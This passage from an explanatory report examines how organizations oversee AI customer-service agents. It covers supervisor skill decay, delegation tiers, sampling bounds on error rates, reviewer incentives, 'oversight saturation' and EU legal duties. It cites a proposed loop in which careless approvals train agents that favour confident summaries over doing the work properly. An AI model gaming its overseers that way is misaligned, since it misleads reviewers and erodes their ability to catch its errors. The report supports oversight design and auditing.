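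The closest evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After hospitals introduced AI that helps to find growths, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent. The study was not an experiment, and the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. But the doctors already had the skill, while the developers and students were still learning.

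### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) link the burden of supervising agents to loss of skill. Organizations rely on people to catch agents' mistakes, which takes attention, knowledge of the case and skill at the work. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of automation weakens all three.

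The argument goes back to Bainbridge, who pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when people seldom need it. People also build that knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. An expert who has spent years watching may therefore have only a beginner's skill when they have to take over. Takeovers are also likely to happen in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual.

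She also doubted that people could keep watch. Even highly motivated people can't sustain visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She worried, too, that later supervisors of an automated plant would lack the first supervisors' experience of running it by hand.

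Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents and add a feedback loop. AI companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads well, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries over agents that do the work properly, and the agents with confident summaries are harder to supervise.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People who oversee agents miss many mistakes | Several experiments show it |
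| They miss more as a session goes on | Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests it |
| People who let AI do a task do worse at it alone | Experiments show it for short tasks and learners; the colonoscopy study suggests it for experts |
| Months of overseeing an agent make people worse at overseeing it | Inferred |
| Careless approvals then train agents that are harder to oversee | Inferred; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" |

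The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which no study has tested by measuring how well the same supervisors detect mistakes before and after months of working with an agent. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own accounts of feeling bored or less sharp. Those accounts show that oversight is unpleasant, but not that it destroys skill.

The step also equates overseeing an agent with letting AI do the work, although careful oversight may itself be practice. A supervisor who checks each refund against the policy applies the policy dozens of times a day and, if audits show which decisions were wrong, gets the feedback that Bainbridge thought necessary. A supervisor who clicks "allow" without checking gets neither the practice nor the feedback. The slogan therefore seems likely to be true of careless oversight but doubtful for careful oversight, and a heavy queue pushes people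 toward the careless kind.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. That is a fair reason to expect slower adaptation, though the people in *Learning to Trust* adapted within 50 trials.

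### Would better checks make the skill unnecessary?

A stronger objection is that better agents and automatic checks will leave people less to catch. If software enforces the refund limit and finds the manager's approval, supervisors don't need to be good at either task. Mitchell and colleagues answer that perfect agents are not realistic and that current rules require human oversight. Those rules explain why organizations must keep supervisors, but they don't explain why the supervisors need to be skilled.

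Gan and Gan examine the objection with a mathematical model of an organization that has an automatic checker and human reviewers, and decides how much practice to pay for. When the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors, so it makes sense for the organization to pay for less practice. In their illustration, an organization with a weak checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first breaks down. An organization with an excellent checker has stopped all routine practice. It detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when the checker breaks down.

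The figures come from assumptions, not from a real organization, and they partly support the objection. Over the long run, including breakdowns, the organization with the excellent checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors and the other misses 15.0 per cent. A firm that cares about its average losses should take the better checker and accept weaker staff.

Whether it can accept them depends on what it can do during a breakdown. Gan and Gan note that an organization needs little or no human reserve if it can safely postpone the decision, suspend the service or fall back on a second check. A shop can usually do this because most refunds can wait a day, but a hospital often can't. The shop can also have its staff hold back a larger share of doubtful cases. In the model, letting people wrongly stop 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent raises worst-case detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

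Postponing refunds works only if somebody knows that the checker has failed. If the company changes its policy and nobody updates the software, the checker will still give every refund a green tick. To notice the failure, the company needs someone who remembers the policy, or a habit of testing the checker on new cases.

Retraining after the failure comes too late, so a shop needs skill in reserve, and Gan and Gan give a rule for how much. If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training starts to help only after *L* periods, an organization that needs skill *K* throughout must begin with at least K / q^(L − 1). Suppose supervisors lose a tenth of their skill each month and retraining takes four months to have any effect. The shop then needs 1/0.9³ (about 1.37) times the required level on the day the checker breaks. Nobody knows the rate of loss for refund work, so a shop would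 have to measure it.

### Practice, rotation and planted errors

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for people supervising agents: regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, enforced breaks, and known errors planted in the agent's output to see who catches them. They drew these measures from research on other kinds of automation and tested none of them with this group.

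Some industries already require practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. Good pilots may seek out more practice, so the study doesn't prove that the rules work.

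Encouraging practice may achieve little if no one tracks how often it happens. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did. A shop that tells its supervisors to handle some refunds themselves "when there is time" should likewise expect little practice, because a busy queue leaves little time for it.

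Taobao's supervisors kept handling most chats themselves, so their job already rotated them between supervising agents and serving customers. Wang and colleagues expect that specialists who only watched agents would intervene sooner but lose touch with customers' problems, and might become exhausted by meeting only angry customers. Taobao did not try using such specialists, so these predictions are untested. The mixed role may also disappear without anyone choosing to end it. If the agent's share of chats rises from 6 per cent to 90, supervisors will be left with only the hardest cases, and newcomers will have no easy ones to learn on.

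To find out whether practice helps, an organization has to test people without the agent or its checker. Gan and Gan use a standard index of how well someone separates good work from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. A supervisor who catches half the errors and rejects 5 per cent of correct refunds scores 1.64. One who catches 90 per cent of the errors and rejects the same share of correct refunds scores 2.93. The score needs to count both kinds of mistake because a supervisor could catch every error by rejecting every refund.

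A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound tickets has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell those two supervisors apart but too large to detect a month's decline in one of them. A shop could instead randomly assign half its supervisors to handle every tenth refund themselves for a year, then compare the two groups' average scores. It would lose the time the agent would have saved on those refunds.

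## How should an organization decide how much authority an agent gets?

A supervisor can refuse a refund, but managers usually decide which tools the agent can use, how many people check its work and how the firm judges those people. Managers sometimes give an agent authority unintentionally. For example, if an agent drafts replies in the window employees use to send them, changing one setting can let the agent send them itself.

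### Writing the authority down

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a "delegation contract" to prevent this. It is an internal record, with no legal force between the parties, of what an agent may do in one workflow, what evidence it needs first and when it must stop. The contract places the agent in one of three tiers:

- Tier 1, advisory: the agent drafts or recommends, and a person acts.
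- Tier 2, conditional automation: the agent takes narrowly defined actions by itself, but only when set checks pass. People handle the exceptions.
- Tier 3, delegated execution: the agent completes a whole class of routine cases without prior approval, while people monitor the results and can withdraw its authority.

These tiers don't quite match the three autonomy modes described earlier. An agent that asks before each refund is closest to Tier 1, because nothing happens until a person agrees. In Tier 2, an action that passes the checks goes ahead without a person seeing it first, so the firm depends heavily on having chosen the right checks.

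The contract requires evidence about each case and about the agent. In Holmström's example of a billing desk, the agent may answer a routine question about an invoice only if it has the invoice, the account status, an approved help article and a match in the ledger. To move up a tier, it also needs a record of good performance at that job, so summarizing tickets well does not qualify it to pay refunds. Holmström considers a capable agent without written limits the most dangerous case, because its good results encourage the firm to use it more widely.

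The manager of the workflow is responsible for the contract. Technical staff test the agent, risk and legal staff review the terms, and a senior manager approves the tier before the agent can change records or write to customers. The firm must approve the agent again after a change to its model, instructions, tools or data sources, or to the policy. It must also do so after an incident or an unexplained change in how often people overrule the agent.

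A contract for the kettle workflow could fit on one page.

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Refunds for goods that customers report as damaged |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Tier 3 | Look up orders and label tickets |
| Tier 2 | Refund up to £50 per order in total, to the original card; send the standard confirmation; close the ticket |
| Tier 1 | Prepare larger refunds for a manager to approve |
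| Forbidden | Change the card, promise anything outside the standard text, or refund an item the shop has already replaced |
| Evidence before payment | Software finds a completed identity check, the right order, the total already refunded and no replacement |
| Stop and escalate | Conflicting records, suspected fraud, a repeat complaint or a missing payment confirmation |
| Monitoring | A monthly random sample of refunds, checked for result and procedure |
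| Suspension | Any supervisor can pause refunds; only the owner can restart them |
| Recertification | After any change to the model, instructions, tools or policy, after a serious error, and every six months |

Under this contract the agent would check the customer's identity, label the £60 ticket and prepare the refund for a manager. It couldn't split the refund into two £30 payments, because the limit applies to the whole order. The contract also sets a different tier for each kind of action, which follows Holmström's advice to treat reading, writing to customers and paying money as separate decisions.

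In a review of how developers and governments manage the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend that agents earn autonomy by showing that they are reliable. They cite a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set. Unlike the framework, the kettle contract lets the agent send an irreversible e-mail without approval, because the fixed wording limits what the agent can promise.

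Holmström supports the idea with argument and a hypothetical example of a billing desk, but nobody has tested whether firms with such contracts make fewer mistakes. A written limit also doesn't prevent an agent from exceeding it unless the refund tool enforces it.

### What 300 clean refunds show

Holmström leaves open how much evidence is enough to move an agent up a tier. An organization can get some of that evidence by checking a random sample of the agent's work. It can also do this instead of reviewing everything, which can cost more than it saves when reviewers catch few errors. Sampling shows how common errors could be in the unchecked work, but it doesn't stop them.

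If a share *e* of refunds contain a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen refunds contain none is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean refunds is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A clean sample of 300 would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, and statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. For any large clean sample, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

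| Serious errors found in 300 refunds | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

Under this bound, a shop that pays 10,000 refunds a month could find no errors in its sample and still pay nearly 100 wrongly. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, it would need to check about 3,000 refunds and find no errors. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against rare but ruinous mistakes, and a cap on payments is a better one.

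A shop should also decide in advance how it will use the result. Suppose it promotes the agent after the first monthly sample of 300 without errors. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing in any one month, but a 45 per cent chance of passing at least once in a year. An agent with a 0.1 per cent error rate would fail the same monthly test about a quarter of the time. Combining the monthly samples reduces both problems more than waiting for a month without errors, as long as the agent stays the same.

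All of these figures assume a random sample. If supervisors pick tickets that look interesting, or check whatever closed on a quiet morning, the 300 refunds show little about the rest. Even a random sample can include too few refunds. If the shop draws 300 tickets from all kinds combined and a tenth of them are refunds, it will check only about 30 refunds, which give an upper bound of 9.5 per cent even if all are clean. The shop should draw a separate sample for each kind of action over which it wants to change the agent's authority.

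The figures also hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *d* of errors, the bound on the true rate is the original bound divided by *d*.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Upper bound after 300 apparently clean refunds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 0% | None |

The last row is realistic for false-passes if reviewers check only the result.

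Reviewers may also do worse as errors become rarer. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a refund trace is a different task, but a shop that tests its reviewers on mostly faulty tickets could easily overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work.

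*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an analysis that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, suggests another way to measure this. An organization has people judge old cases with ample time, then compares their judgments with what reviewers catch under their usual workload. This method uses the agent's real mistakes, but it leaves out any that the people given ample time also miss.

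Finally, the upper bound applies only to the version of the agent and the mix of claims that were sampled. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, so that 150 of the 300 clean refunds come from the new version, the upper bound for that version is 2 per cent. Even if the agent stays the same, the shop may receive more false claims just below £50 once people discover that nobody checks refunds under that limit. Reviewing 300 refunds at five minutes each takes 25 hours, which is a lot of work to repeat after every small change to the instructions. The shop could replay a fixed set of old tickets after small changes and take a fresh sample only after larger ones, but it should then be somewhat less confident in the old bound.

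### What reviewers are paid and blamed for

A firm can write a sensible contract and still reward supervisors for ignoring it. Suppose reading a trace properly takes three minutes and clicking "allow" after a glance takes one. In an eight-hour shift, a careful supervisor handles 160 refunds and a careless one handles 480. If 3 per cent of refunds are wrong, the careful supervisor has about five errors to find and may save the shop a few hundred pounds. But a manager who counts only tickets per hour will see only that the careful supervisor works at a third of the speed.

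Holmström argues that volume targets reward quick acceptance and make checking "slower, socially awkward, and economically disfavored". That is plausible, but the article doesn't test it, and neither did the Taobao trial, which didn't vary supervisors' pay.

People can also gain directly from approving an agent's work. A manager whose bonus depends on the share of tickets closed without human help has a reason to discourage escalation. So does a reviewer who chose the agent, or whose team gets credit for the savings. An organization can't detect this problem from how often people overrule the agent, because that rate falls both when the agent improves and when reviewers stop checking its work. Someone who gains nothing from approval should audit a random sample of accepted and rejected work, and judge reviewers both on the bad work they accepted and on the good work they rejected.

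Experimental evidence supports holding people accountable for accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people an automated aid that sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those who were told this made fewer errors that automation encourages, such as missing a problem the aid had not flagged. This is stronger evidence than the main comparisons by Le and Kunz, which relied on how accountable people felt, because the researchers set the accountability themselves. But the experiment used a laboratory task and an older kind of automation, and it can't show whether the effect would last through months of handling refunds.

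In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, people who expected to justify how they reached their judgments made better calibrated ones, while people accountable only for outcomes did not. This suggests asking service desk supervisors to explain how they checked a refund, which would also give them a reason to look for false-passes.

Holding reviewers accountable can't improve their checking if they can't see the mistake, as when a short prompt leaves out the identity check. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A supervisor who expects such blame may start rejecting or escalating almost everything, which will cause delays. If an audit finds an error that the reviewer's screen didn't show, the shop should change the screen without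 lowering the reviewer's score.

### More work than people can check

Good incentives won't help if agents produce work faster than people can examine it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "oversight saturation", and it can go on for a long time before a serious error exposes it. The paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure how often this happens in service firms.

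Suppose four supervisors each work 20 days a month and can properly review 60 refunds a day. Together they can check 4,800 refunds a month. If the shop pays 10,000 refunds a month and requires a person to approve each one, every supervisor must approve 125 a day, with less than half the time they need for each. The shop will have a record of human approval for every refund, even though the supervisors didn't have time to check them all properly.

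The shop could instead use 300 of the 4,800 reviews for a random sample, some for cases the agent must escalate, and the rest for refunds that software flags as risky. It would need to keep some reviewer time free, because a faulty update could double escalations overnight.

The Gradient Institute's analysis recommends tracking how long approvals wait and, for each reviewer, how many they handle per hour, how long they spend on each, how often they escalate a case or overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The count of planted errors caught is the most informative measure, because the others don't show whether anyone noticed a mistake. The analysis also recommends that reviewers be able to pause a workflow, withdraw the agent's access to a tool and reverse staged actions. Without these powers, a reviewer who notices the same error in ten refunds can only refuse them one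 at a time.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, Article 14, probably doesn't cover the kettle agent, because it applies only to "high-risk" systems. These are AI in certain regulated products and systems for uses on a fixed list, which doesn't include ordinary shop refunds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. They also place customer support and complaint handling around credit decisions outside the high-risk class, as long as the system doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness. The guidelines are a draft and, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, not legally binding.

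Some service agents do fall under the rule. The list includes agents that grant or reclaim essential benefits for a public authority and agents that score people's creditworthiness. Having a person give final approval doesn't by itself take such a system off the list.

Even for these uses, the duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that systems in use before the 2027 date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

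According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an AI system's provider, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, carries out any oversight measures the provider leaves to deployers. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A firm that developed nothing can also become a provider, for example by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose (Data Protection Report, 2026).

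*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause overreliance. The provider can warn supervisors about overreliance, but the deployer decides how long their queue is and whether they get a bonus for speed.

The Act could also cover software that monitors the supervisors, even if it doesn't cover the agent they supervise. Under the draft guidelines, an AI system is high-risk if an employer uses it to evaluate workers' performance or to assign tasks based on their behaviour. If a shop uses an AI system to score its supervisors on planted errors and report the scores to managers, it may therefore have more duties for that system than for the refund agent. The guidelines exclude systems that support workers and raise possible problems only with the workers themselves.

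One duty already applies to ordinary service agents. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

Data protection law may matter more for refunds. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The duty falls on the organization that decides how to use the data, which here is the shop, not the maker of the model.

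Paying a customer £40 is unlikely to raise a problem under this article. Refusing money the customer is legally owed is a harder case, and lawyers could disagree about whether a small refund is significant enough. A cautious shop could let its agent grant small refunds but have a person decide on refusals.

That person has to make a real decision. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A supervisor who approves whatever the agent proposes may therefore give the shop little legal protection. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025, and the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 that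 November, so a firm should check the current rule where it operates.

A company may also have to honour promises made by its system. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the case about the chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another.

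The decision came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also concerned a false statement, not a payment or a changed booking. But a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result two weeks later. A business information service had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service blamed its automated process, but the court held the service responsible because it had chosen to use that process. Neither ruling settles whether a shop can recover a refund that its agent paid by mistake.

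### Firms that changed their minds

Some firms already let agents handle refunds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions such an agent at the American radio company SiriusXM. Companies rarely publish the error rates behind such decisions, so outsiders must mostly rely on the reasons managers give.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, and compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees. The assistant's tasks included refunds and returns. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

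Klarna kept the assistant but changed what customers could do when it couldn't help them. Many reports called this a reversal, but later in 2025 Klarna put the assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 850 employees. Klarna's figures measure the volume of work, so they don't show whether the assistant originally had too much authority.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia instead announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls reaching staff by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not considered the workload properly and let the employees keep their jobs. It had relied on a forecast of how much work would remain for staff, when it could have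 measured the actual amount from a few more months of call records.
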